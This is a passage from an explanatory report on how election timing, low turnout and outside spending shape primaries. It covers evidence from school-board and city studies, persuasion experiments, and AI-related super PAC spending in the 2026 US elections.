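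De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw also found no clear change in policy, including spending, the number and average pay of public employees, gay rights and housing permits. Moving on-cycle changed the average pay of city workers by between a 1% cut and a 2% rise. The estimate for spending per resident is less precise, ranging from an 8% cut to a 1% rise, and an 8% cut would matter a great deal to a city. They acknowledge that they did not look separately at police and firefighters, whose unions are strong. Hartney and Hayes cite earlier work by Anzia that found higher pay for firefighters in cities with off-cycle elections.

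The evidence has changed most on housing. *Election Timing and the Politics of Urban Growth* (Ornstein, 2019) matched voters to property tax records and found that homeowners make up a significantly larger share of the electorate in off-cycle city elections than in presidential ones. Homeowners are more likely to want strict limits on building. In California, off-cycle cities issued fewer permits for new homes, and local votes to allow new housing failed more often off-cycle. But De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw estimate about a fifth fewer flats and other multi-family homes in cities that moved on-cycle, where building should have increased if timing were the cause. The range around their estimate is wide, from about 40% fewer to 6% more. They add that a 2024 study by Ornstein also found no clear effect on policy in California cities that changed their election dates under a later state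 law.

### Why the results differ

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. A district that votes in odd years may long have been bigger, denser or more sympathetic to teachers than one that votes in even years. Comparing the same district before and after it changes its election date removes the influence of anything about it that stays constant. Using a single set of districts, Berry and Gersen found that the effect shrank as the comparison became tighter.

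Anzia's Texas study also used a tighter comparison, and Berry and Gersen note that its estimate was about one percentage point, close to their own, even though one legislature forced districts to move and the other let them choose. The best estimate is therefore that moving on-cycle lowers teachers' pay by about 1%, or roughly $600 a year on a salary of $62,000. The crowded-ballot test's estimate of zero is too imprecise to overturn this. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw found no such effect in cities and counties, but still conclude from the earlier research that moving on-cycle probably lowers teachers' pay. The argument is now mostly about whether 1% is a lot. It is small for a change that more than doubles turnout, and Berry and Gersen conclude that the smaller shifts in turnout in state and national elections would be unlikely to change policy much.

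Nobody has put the findings on representation in school boards and large cities through the same test. They may shrink too.

Studies also measure different outcomes. A city's total spending reflects what dozens of groups and most residents want, so one organized group might win something valuable without changing the total. If firefighters got a 3% raise and the city paid for it by leaving library jobs unfilled, total spending would stay the same. Averages across cities can also hide effects. Dynes and colleagues found that off-cycle elections led to extra spending on employees where residents were conservative, but those places would be only part of the sample in a study of all cities. Checking whether a specific group won a specific demand is a fairer test of the theory, but it also lets researchers choose the cases where an effect is most likely.

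A school board deals with one dominant union, whose usual allies are parents' associations and other school employees. A city government hears from developers, police unions, shopkeepers and neighbourhood associations that want different things, and their efforts may offset each other. For this reason, Anzia expected the theory to be harder to test in cities and states. The effect of election timing may also be harder to detect in larger places. A few hundred votes can decide an election in a small town, but the cities and counties that de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw studied were medium or large.

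### What carries over to AI policy

Nobody has studied election timing and AI law, so the school and city research is useful only by analogy. The clearest effect in that research is on the pay of people who live and vote in the place whose officials set it. AI companies and safety groups have few such members. The lesson from Dynes and colleagues is that timing matters when an organized group wants something most residents do not. This applies better to the companies, which want lighter regulation, than to the safety groups, which want more. But the public employees in that study had many local voters among them, as well as an unpopular demand.

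Like Ornstein's homeowners, residents who oppose data centres care about what is built near their homes. On their own, the 2019 results suggest that off-cycle elections help such residents block projects. The later studies make that doubtful, though they all concern housing. A data centre is a single large project that a few county commissioners can approve or reject by one vote, while pay and permit totals are averages over many decisions. An effect too small to change those averages could still decide a close vote, although researchers would find it very hard to detect.

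Voters' age may matter more for data centres than the turnout of any organized group. The pass rates that Kogan and colleagues report are consistent with older people opposing school taxes they had to pay and supporting those they did not, but the rates do not show how any age group voted. A data centre might raise both county tax revenue and electricity bills. Older voters' support could depend on how the county and the utility divide the costs, and a developer might win them over by promising lower property taxes.

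Most of the AI money has gone to party primaries, for which the evidence is weak. Anzia's 2011 study included school boards whose elections shared a date with a national primary. Teachers in those districts did not earn statistically significantly more than teachers in districts that voted on general-election days, and districts that voted on neither day paid more than both. Taken at face value, this suggests that organized groups have no special advantage on primary day.

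Yet the electorate on primary day resembles the one at a special election. In Ohio, according to Kogan and colleagues, turnout for school votes was 30% at primaries, where school employees made up 8.4% of voters, and 26% at special elections, where they made up 9.2%. If a larger share of ballots were enough to give a union influence, the union should have had nearly as much influence in primaries as in special elections. Heavy campaigning by parties and national groups may have outweighed the local union's efforts, as Anzia expected. The difference in pay may also have been too small for the test to detect, particularly if the true effect of timing is only 1%.

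Neither result transfers easily to a race for Congress. A school board contest gets little attention on a primary ballot compared with the race for Congress. In a congressional primary, the AI groups and their opponents are the ones running the campaigns that might draw attention away from a teachers' union. Primaries do resemble school board elections in one way, because school board ballots often carry no party labels and every candidate in a party primary has the same one. Anzia expects party labels to reduce the advantage of organized groups, because labels help voters who know little else about the candidates.

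There is even less evidence for state legislatures. In 2011 Anzia asked whether the make-up of the electorate in state legislative races depends on having a presidential race on the ballot, but left the question for others. The studies here cover school boards, cities and counties. The four states that elect their legislators in odd years would be natural places to test the theory, but they are too few to compare with much confidence. Minnesota's figures suggest that any effect would be modest. If they held elsewhere, a fall in turnout from 20% of registered voters, about what Nevada's 2026 primary drew, to 15% would be associated with a gain of about 0.5% in teachers' pay.

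All of this research concerns groups whose main asset is members who vote, so it does not show what happens when a group with few members spends several million dollars on advertising in a low-turnout race. The most relevant part is Kogan and colleagues' guess that older voters follow endorsements, since a super PAC can also tell people whom to support. But a teachers' union is a familiar local institution, while voters may know nothing about the committee named at the end of an advertisement.

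## Why campaign money can count for more in primaries

A group with few members has to win votes from nonmembers, usually by paying for advertisements, mail, phone calls and canvassers. It can use these to mobilize supporters or to persuade other voters. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman point out in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that persuasion can be worth twice as much per person, because a voter who switches adds one vote to a candidate's total and takes one away from the opponent, while a new voter only adds one.

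Mobilization does work. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, report that door-to-door canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly two percentage points in 2016. *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* describes an experiment, conducted with a political action committee, that covered 83,800 people in New Hampshire. Its appeal raised turnout in the Republican primary among undeclared voters who looked likely to vote Democratic in November. Since most people stay home on primary day, a campaign has many non-voters to mobilize. But it has to know which of them would vote its way, and when the candidates are unknown, most non-voters have no preference yet.

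### What a missing party label changes

Kalla and Broockman focused mainly on persuasion. They combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own, run with the labour organisation Working America. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of zero. Their best guess is that it persuades one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

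Their explanation for this is that by November, voters have heard most of what a campaign could tell them, and nearly everyone who leans towards a party votes by party label. A Democrat who learns something unwelcome about the Democratic nominee would have to vote for a Republican, or for nobody, to act on it, whereas in a primary they can pick another Democrat.

One of their 2016 experiments in North Carolina compared races with and without party labels. After talking to people about the presidential and Senate contests, canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor and a non-partisan race for the state Supreme Court. Support for the recommended candidate rose by about nine points in the court race and by less than four in the governor's race, and only the increase in the court race was statistically significant. The missing party label may not fully explain the difference, because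 voters also know less about judges than about governors.

Two experiments from 2015 help separate the effect of party labels from that of low turnout. In Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary, canvassers visited voters six weeks before election day. A week later, support for their candidate was about 11 points higher among the people they had talked to. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still nine points, though too uncertain to rule out zero. In a special election for the Washington state legislature, where party labels did guide voters, canvassing raised support by six points at first, but after the election Kalla and Broockman could no longer detect an effect. Special elections usually draw few voters, so low turnout did not make persuasion last there. If that holds elsewhere, money has an advantage in party primaries but not in every low-turnout election.

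There is much less evidence on primaries than on general elections. An earlier draft of the article pooled seven estimates from primaries and found an average effect of 4.5 points, with a plausible range of -1.4 to 10.4. The largest effects came from small experiments with wide margins of error. The two most precise estimates were 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for recorded phone calls. A one-point effect is larger than the general-election average but would decide only close races.

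### Television and unfamiliar candidates

Television advertising takes almost half of a typical congressional campaign's budget (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*), but Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on it. Other political scientists have compared its effects in more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. One of their methods followed all counties over time. The other compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets, where similar people saw different numbers of advertisements. The table shows how much a candidate's share of the vote rose for every 100 more airings than the opponent had in the last two months of the campaign. Each range covers the results of both methods.

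| Office | Gain in vote share per 100 extra airings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Advertisements influence voters more when voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 47% of people could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, and advertising reduced these "don't know" answers far more in House races than in presidential ones. Advertising had no consistent effect on the balance of Democrats and Republicans who turned out, so most of its effect seems to come from persuasion. Advertising also costs less per vote in races further down the ballot, at about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor.

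Even so, a lead of 1,000 airings in a House race was worth less than one percentage point. The comparison also leaves out primaries and state legislative races. Candidates in a House primary are usually less familiar to voters than the eventual nominees, and party labels don't distinguish them, so advertising should move more votes in primaries. This is an inference from the pattern in the table, and no comparable study of primaries has confirmed it.

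Newer experiments support this view but don't settle the matter. Hewitt and colleagues obtained every experiment that left-leaning campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement changed immediate voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 1.2 points in that year's other races. In the 2018 races, none of them presidential, the average was 2.3 points. Because the archive is complete, these averages include any advertisements that failed. But people saw the advertisements in a survey and answered immediately, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns.

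They also found that standard theories of persuasion, such as the idea that attacks work better than praise, could rarely predict which advertisements would do well. A campaign therefore has to test its own advertisements, and their simulations suggest that it should spend more than a tenth of its media budget on doing so. A better advertisement is worth more to a campaign that can show it to more people, so testing adds to the advantage of rich groups.

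*Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice* followed 31,254 people through the 2024 primaries and general elections in 27 congressional districts. In both kinds of election, learning that they agreed with a candidate on an issue made people about 14 points more likely to vote for that candidate. But primary voters knew less about which candidate was closest to their views, because they couldn't infer it from the parties' reputations as general-election voters could. A group that tells voters where a candidate stands is therefore more likely to tell them something new in a primary.

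### Are primary voters a different kind of voter?

Another explanation for organized groups' influence in primaries is that primary voters are more extreme than other people. If so, a group with unusual views might do well there without persuading anyone.

In *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates*, Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues (2020) compared primary voters with their party's other voters, using turnout records and five surveys from 2008 to 2014. The two groups had similar policy views and demographic traits, and they were just as similar in primaries open to people outside the party.

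An earlier study, Hill's (2015) *Institution of Nomination and the Policy Ideology of Primary Electorates*, is less reassuring. Hill used surveys of about 55,000 people in each of 2010 and 2012, checked official records to see who had voted, and scored their answers to 17 policy questions. The views of primary voters differed from those of the general electorate in every House district, and from those of people who supported the same party in November in almost every district. Like Sides and colleagues, Hill found no sign that closing primaries to outsiders made their voters more extreme.

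The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a gap between primary and general-election voters can exist almost everywhere and still be small. Fowler and Fu (2026) cite both studies and conclude that primary voters are more extreme, but only modestly. They add that there is little evidence that primaries systematically select more extreme politicians. When states replaced party conventions with primaries, their members of Congress became, if anything, less extreme.

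Primary voters may also differ in how they feel about the other party. In 2024, Laurel Harbridge-Yong surveyed people in California, Michigan and Nevada and found that likely primary voters were more ideologically extreme than the general population and more likely to see the other party as a threat to the country (*Do US Elections Have a Primary Problem*, Institute for Policy Research). Most of these differences also appeared between likely primary voters and likely general-election voters.

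Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. In the Unite America report *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, Cerrone (2026) compares primary voters with all adults and, like Ferrer, finds far fewer independents among primary voters. That gap is large mainly because party primaries choose party nominees, and it is compatible with Sides and colleagues' finding that partisans who vote in primaries resemble those who do not.

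The small ideological difference between a party's primary voters and its other supporters gives AI groups little to exploit, especially as opinions about AI may not follow the usual liberal-conservative divide. The absence of the other party's voters matters more. In a safe seat that splits 60 to 40, the larger party's primary leaves out nearly everyone in the other 40%, even if its voters are typical of the party.

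### How many votes have to move

The number of votes that a group needs depends on how many people vote and how close the race is. If V people vote and the leader's margin is m, the leader is ahead by m·V votes. Every voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so changing the winner takes slightly more than

m·V / 2

switched votes. The table applies a 4-point margin to two electorates, one roughly the size of a primary's in a safe House seat and one roughly the size of a House district's in November.

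| | 60,000 ballots | 300,000 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage in votes | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Switched votes needed | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| New voters needed if nobody switches | 2,400 | 12,000 |

The smaller race needs a fifth as many switched votes, but it also has a fifth as many voters, so in both races the group has to change the minds of 2% of the electorate. The saving comes from the lower cost of reaching a smaller electorate, as Anzia suggested for off-cycle elections. If a full programme of mail, calls and online advertising costs $10 per voter, covering everyone costs $600,000 in the smaller race and $3 million in the larger one. Television offers less of a saving because stations charge for their whole audience, including people who will not vote and people who live in other districts.

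The missing party label would add to that saving. If the $10-per-voter programme persuades 2% of primary voters but only 0.5% of general-election voters, a switched vote costs $500 in the primary and $2,000 in November. The 1,200 switches in the primary then cost $600,000, and the 6,000 in November cost $12 million. The size of the electorate accounts for a factor of five in this 20-fold difference, and persuasion accounts for a factor of four. The persuasion rates are invented, and real ones could be much closer together.

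A crowded primary can lower the number of votes needed to win. With five candidates, 30% of the vote might be enough, or 18,000 of 60,000 votes. A group can help an unknown candidate reach that total without winning over a majority. But a vote taken from a third candidate closes the gap with the leader by only one, while a vote taken from the leader closes it by two. An attack on the leader may also send votes to any of the other candidates, including one the group likes even less.

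### When a rival spends too

These sums assume that nobody answers the group's spending. A simple contest model adds a rival. If the group spends A and its rival spends B, the group's chance of winning is

A / (A + B)

A group that spends $1 million against a rival's $250,000 has an 80% chance of winning. If the rival also spends $1 million, the chance falls to 50%, and it stays there if both spend $5 million. Extra money also has less effect as total spending grows. Another $1 million raises the group's chance from 50% to 67% when each side has already spent $1 million, but only to 52% when each has spent $10 million.

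The model also predicts how much the two sides will spend. Suppose that winning the seat is worth W dollars to each side. The group gains from spending more until the last dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when W·B / (A + B)² = 1. If both sides reason this way, they spend the same amount, A = B = W/4. Together they spend half of what the seat is worth to each of them, and each has an even chance of winning.

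Primaries are attractive in this model mainly because B is often small. Only the two parties' main super PACs can easily match the largest outside groups, and they rarely spend large sums in primaries, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) observes. They save their money for competitive districts in November. The advantage lasts only until someone else spends on the other side.

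Kenkel and Meisels (2023) built a fuller version of the model and fitted it to House elections from 2004 to 2020. In their version, several groups can back the same candidate, and each has a reason to let the others pay because all of them benefit if the candidate wins. A group may also spend to gain access to a future member of Congress who rewards supporters in proportion to what they spent. This gives the group a reason to spend even when its money is unlikely to change the result.

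Micatka, Tolbert and Boatright (2024) find that competitive races for Senate and governor raise turnout in primaries of every type. If a costly contest also draws more people to the polls, each side needs more votes to win.

The simple model also leaves out the candidates. Super PACs spent about $46 million in New York City's 2025 primaries, nearly 20% more than in 2021, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). Most of it went into the mayoral race, where the largest committee supported former governor Andrew Cuomo. Cuomo lost the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani, a state legislator few New Yorkers had known a year earlier.

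### Single-issue money before 2026

Before Leading the Future, three committees had tested the idea that money for one cause can decide primaries. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee, was the model for Leading the Future. Protect Our Future, funded largely by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, wanted members of Congress who would work to prevent pandemics. The United Democracy Project is the super PAC of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which lobbies for close ties with Israel. The sums are approximate.

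| Committee | Primary | Aim | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | Oregon, 6th district, May 2022 | Elect Carrick Flynn | over $10 million | Flynn lost, 18% to 37% |
| Fairshake | California, US Senate, March 2024 | Defeat Katie Porter | $10 million | Porter came third with 15% |
| United Democracy Project | California, 47th district, March 2024 | Defeat Dave Min | over $4 million | Min advanced and later won the seat |
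| United Democracy Project | New York, 16th district, June 2024 | Defeat Jamaal Bowman | nearly $15 million | Bowman lost by 17 points |
| United Democracy Project | Missouri, 1st district, August 2024 | Defeat Cori Bush | over $8 million | Bush lost by about 6 points |

The Oregon race had nearly all the conditions that should favour money. The seat was new, the field was crowded and few voters knew the candidates. Flynn, a researcher who had never run for office, also received close to $1 million from the Democrats' House Majority PAC, a party committee that usually stays out of primaries. Protect Our Future spent more than $750 for each of the roughly 13,000 votes Flynn won. The winner, Andrea Salinas, was a state legislator with local endorsements. Flynn's rivals used the source of his money against him. Advertising can make a name familiar, but it did not persuade enough voters to prefer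 Flynn.

Fairshake probably did not decide the race, although Porter's defeat looks like a success for the committee and other politicians may have taken it as a warning. The committee's advertisements attacked Porter over campaign donations and did not mention cryptocurrency. Only the top two candidates went on to November, and Porter finished more than a million votes behind the second, the Republican Steve Garvey. At the television study's estimate of $200 per vote in Senate races, $10 million would move about 50,000 votes. Even if advertising were ten times as effective in a primary, it would not have closed the gap. The eventual winner, Adam Schiff, had also run advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans.

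The New York and Missouri races are better evidence that money can matter, and Missouri is the stronger case. In New York, Bowman would have needed about 6,700 of roughly 78,000 voters to switch. A poll for another pro-Israel group had put his opponent George Latimer, a popular county executive, well ahead in March, before the United Democracy Project began advertising. In Missouri, Bush would have won if about 3,400 of 124,000 voters had switched, and spending of more than $8 million could plausibly have moved that many.

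Both incumbents also had weaknesses unrelated to the committee. Third Way's *The 2024 Primary Losers* reports that in the 2021–23 Congress, Bush voted against President Biden's agenda third most often among House Democrats, and Bowman sixth most often. Third Way is a centrist Democratic group that has its own quarrel with the party's left, but the voting records are public. The report adds that the committee opposed the two over Israel but did little advertising about it. This fits the evidence on persuasion, since a group has no reason to advertise a cause that most voters don't care about. It also means that a victory is weak evidence that voters agree with the group.

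### Why a high win rate proves little

Committees like to advertise their win rates. About nine in ten of the candidates whom Fairshake and its affiliates backed in 2024 won, and officials in both parties noticed. Unite America's *Illinois Democratic Primaries* uses three decades of data to show that ideological super PACs now account for the largest share of outside spending in congressional primaries, and argues that money "regularly changes outcomes" there. The growth in spending is easy to establish, but its effect on results is much harder to isolate because groups choose whom to support and may pick likely winners.

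Goodliffe and Herrnson found that candidates' attributes and the electoral context influence where super PACs spend. Many of the candidates super PACs support would have won anyway. Only four of the nearly 400 House incumbents who sought re-election in 2024 lost a primary. A committee that endorsed all of these incumbents and spent nothing would have seen about 99% of them win their primaries.

Suppose a group backs 20 candidates who would each have a 90% chance of winning without its help. It should expect to win 18 races if its money has no effect, and 19 if its money raises each candidate's chance to 95%. Luck alone moves the total by one or two, so nobody could tell from the results whether the money helped. Another group might back ten outsiders with a 10% chance each and raise their chances to 30%. It would win about three of the ten races and look like a failure, although it would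 have caused about two of those wins.

Access-seeking makes it even harder to judge money's effect from win rates. A group that wants a grateful member of Congress, as in Kenkel and Meisels' model, has good reason to back probable winners, so a high win rate is a sign of careful selection. A group may also spend heavily in races its side is losing, and a simple comparison would then understate the money's effect.

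Better tests compare a result with what was likely before the money was spent. Polls taken before the advertising can help, as in Bowman's race. So can the margin, since spending would need a much larger effect to decide a 17-point race than a 6-point one. Randomized experiments are stronger still, but they measure the effect of one advertisement or one visit while the rest of the campaign stays the same, so they do not capture what a rival spends in response.

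In Anzia's theory, a group has influence before anyone votes, when candidates adopt its positions or decide not to run. Win rates don't measure this influence either, and claims about it are hard to check because politicians seldom explain why they avoided a fight.

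## What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

In 2026, AI companies, their investors and campaigners for stricter rules spent money on dozens of contests, from the US Senate to the Texas House of Representatives. They mostly lost the congressional races that drew the most money and attention. In California, technology companies and investors won most of the state legislative races they spent heavily on, where voters usually know little about the candidates. We would expect this contrast if money has more influence in races that few people follow. But the two sets of races differed in other ways, and some of the California donors seem to have cared more about unions and taxes than about AI.

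### What the totals for Congress count

Using campaign finance records, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million in congressional primaries. That total excludes the general election and AI committees outside the two networks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts spending by all AI super PACs over the whole election cycle at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

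The much larger figure of $250 million in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, includes money from the cryptocurrency industry, which makes up more than two-thirds of it. White's tracker covers only federal elections, so neither of its totals includes money for statehouse races.

The $79 million averages about $1.2 million per seat, but the groups spread it very unevenly. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, and $21.3 million of that, or 42%, went into one House race in Manhattan. The groups that want stricter rules concentrated their spending even more, with $19 million of the nearly $28 million they had spent on 2026 elections by late June going to the same race, according to figures in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

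AI groups also spent far more in primaries than in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One reason to start with primaries is that a dollar may have more influence when fewer people vote, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* suggested in March. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become, which may explain why they pulled back later.

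### The Bores race

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. On 23 June Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers the Upper East and West Sides of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was all but certain to win in November (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Nadler, the retiring member, had first won election in 1992. Campaign money should matter most in a race like this one, with no incumbent and eight candidates whom voters could not tell apart by party.

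Reporters agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, but they give different figures for the money on the other side. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First. Rogelberg reports $19 million, counting all the super PACs that favour strict AI rules. Sledge reports only that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Bores after subtracting Leading the Future's share. The difference of about $2 million between Sledge and Stan may come from how each treated payments by Public First's committees. On all three counts, the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than three to two.

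Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%. City & State (2026) put the margin at roughly four points with 98% of ballot scanners reporting. Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode told Axios that Bores had come "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. If that means 3,000 to 5,000 votes, a four-point margin implies that 75,000 to 125,000 people voted and 26,000 to 44,000 of them chose Bores.

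On that rough estimate, the groups supporting Bores spent between $340 and $720 per vote he received, which is comparable to the $750 or more per vote that Protect Our Future spent on Carrick Flynn in Oregon in 2022. If 100,000 people voted, the AI groups on both sides spent a total of $230 to $270 per ballot. These are averages, and Bores would have won many votes without any help, so each extra vote that the money brought in must have cost much more. The result would have changed if about 2% of voters, or 2,000 of 100,000, had switched from Lasher to Bores.

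The polls do not show clearly how much difference the money made. In early March, after the networks had spent a combined $2.55 million, Transformer obtained a poll from each. Public First's poll had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's had Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, behind Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, at 23%. A third poll, for the candidate George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. All three came from groups or candidates with a stake in the race, so a fair estimate is that Bores had between a tenth and a fifth of the vote at that point. He finished with about a third.

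Calvin attributes Bores's rise to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks, and told Axios that Bores had been in single digits before they began. This may be right, but Calvin's organisation campaigned for the same kind of law as Bores did, and the rise coincided with well over $10 million of advertising supporting Bores. Lasher rose at least as much over the same months, from between 6% and 19% to 39%, without significant money from any AI company.

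Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul also endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March. If only the AI groups' money counted, the simple contest model would give Bores about a two-in-three chance of winning. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million to Lasher's side lowers that to about even.

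City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, along with Lasher and Michael Bloomberg, but Lasher's positions make it hard to see the result as a win for OpenAI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a halt to data-centre building, and on election night promised not to take cues from either AI company. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but another supporter won the seat. Even if the group's advertising decided who won, it changed very little about how Manhattan's representative is likely to vote on AI.

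Leading the Future may also have wanted to influence politicians beyond the races it spent on. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians that pushing for regulation without the industry's input will make them a target. Public First sends the opposite signal, that it will support politicians who lead on regulation. Election results would not show whether Leading the Future's spending deterred other politicians, and the other early evidence that it did is weak. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article, and Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat.

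### Illinois and Texas in March

The first primaries of the year had already produced mixed results. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent almost $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries, most of it from cryptocurrency (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the nomination for the US Senate. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who had backed state laws on AI and cryptocurrency and won a US House nomination.

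The AI groups opposed each other in the primary for the House seat that Robin Kelly was leaving. Think Big, a Leading the Future committee, spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had once pleaded guilty in a fraud case. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a committee in the Public First network, spent about $1 million against him. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. The race was a smaller example of both sides of the AI argument fighting over the same seat, though Kovacevich later described the Manhattan race as the only one. Both committees opposed progressive candidates who wanted heavier regulation, so neither was defending a strong regulator. Jackson's defeat is also weak evidence of Public First's influence, because Fairshake had spent more than $800,000 against another of Miller's rivals, and Jackson's record gave voters other reasons to reject him.

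Leading the Future did better in Texas. By mid-March, AI super PACs had backed seven congressional candidates there with more than $2.8 million, according to The Texas Tribune, mostly from Leading the Future's Republican committee, American Mission. Many of the races were open and crowded because several members of Congress were retiring.

| Candidate | AI committee's spending | What happened by mid-March |
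|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (Republican) | $747,000, American Mission | Won the nomination |
| Jessica Steinmann (Republican) | $511,000, American Mission | Won the nomination |
| Jace Yarbrough (Republican) | almost $130,000, American Mission | Won after the runner-up withdrew |
| Tom Sell (Republican) | $579,000, American Mission | Led with 40%, went to a runoff |
| Carlos De La Cruz (Republican) | almost $480,000, Defending Our Values | Went to a runoff |
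| Alex Mealer (Republican) | $234,000, Defending Our Values | Still in the race |
| Colin Allred (Democrat) | almost $150,000, Jobs and Democracy | Went to a runoff |

Public First has two committees, Defending Our Values and Jobs and Democracy, one for each party. Much less was spent in Texas than in Manhattan, but the money may have mattered more there. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, and nobody on the other side of the AI debate tried to match it. In a crowded race for an open seat, that much advertising might well decide whether a candidate wins.

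Some of the Texas results are weaker evidence than others of what the money achieved. American Mission began spending on Sell's race only after the first round, in which Sell had won more than twice as many votes as anyone else. Yarbrough won the nomination because a rival withdrew. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the committees were trying to elect "kindred spirits" rather than to change the minds of politicians who disagreed with them. The policy gain from each victory therefore depends on whether a less friendly candidate would otherwise have won. In a Republican primary where most candidates already wanted light regulation, the gain could be close to zero.

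### A Democratic November

Leading the Future spent cautiously after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny. It spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly in safe seats, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million of a fund that began at around $100 million.

The AI groups' largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In late October, five per cent of the AI groups' direct spending would have been only about $3 million, so some of the South Carolina money probably arrived in the last days of the campaign.

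The defeat is poor evidence that advertising failed. Democrats won control of Congress that day, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost. Voters' opinions of data centres may have contributed to the swing, but so did the other things that hurt a president's party in a midterm.

White's count for the two industries together has the same limitation. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the whole general election, so most of that money must have come from cryptocurrency groups. White adds that most of the races the two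 industries entered were for safe seats that their candidates were always going to win.

Republicans backed by the camp that wants stricter AI rules were among the losers in the Democratic wave. Public First therefore read too much about AI into the results when, according to Stan, it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

### California's legislature

Technology money got its best results in California's 2026 legislative races, which drew much less national attention. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on these races, and at least nine of the Democrats they supported won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). That spending was nearly two-thirds of what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress nationwide.

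Two new committees did most of the spending. Grow California, whose main donors are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, which gets most of its money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Both mainly backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, and together they accounted for 30% of outside spending on the state's legislative races. California limits a person's donations to a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election but does not limit outside spending.

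*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports a lower figure for technology's share, finding that technology interests had provided at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups in legislative races. That figure counts what technology donors gave to all committees, whereas the 30% is the share of all outside spending that came from two committees. The article also reports that total spending on Assembly and Senate races passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in all of 2022.

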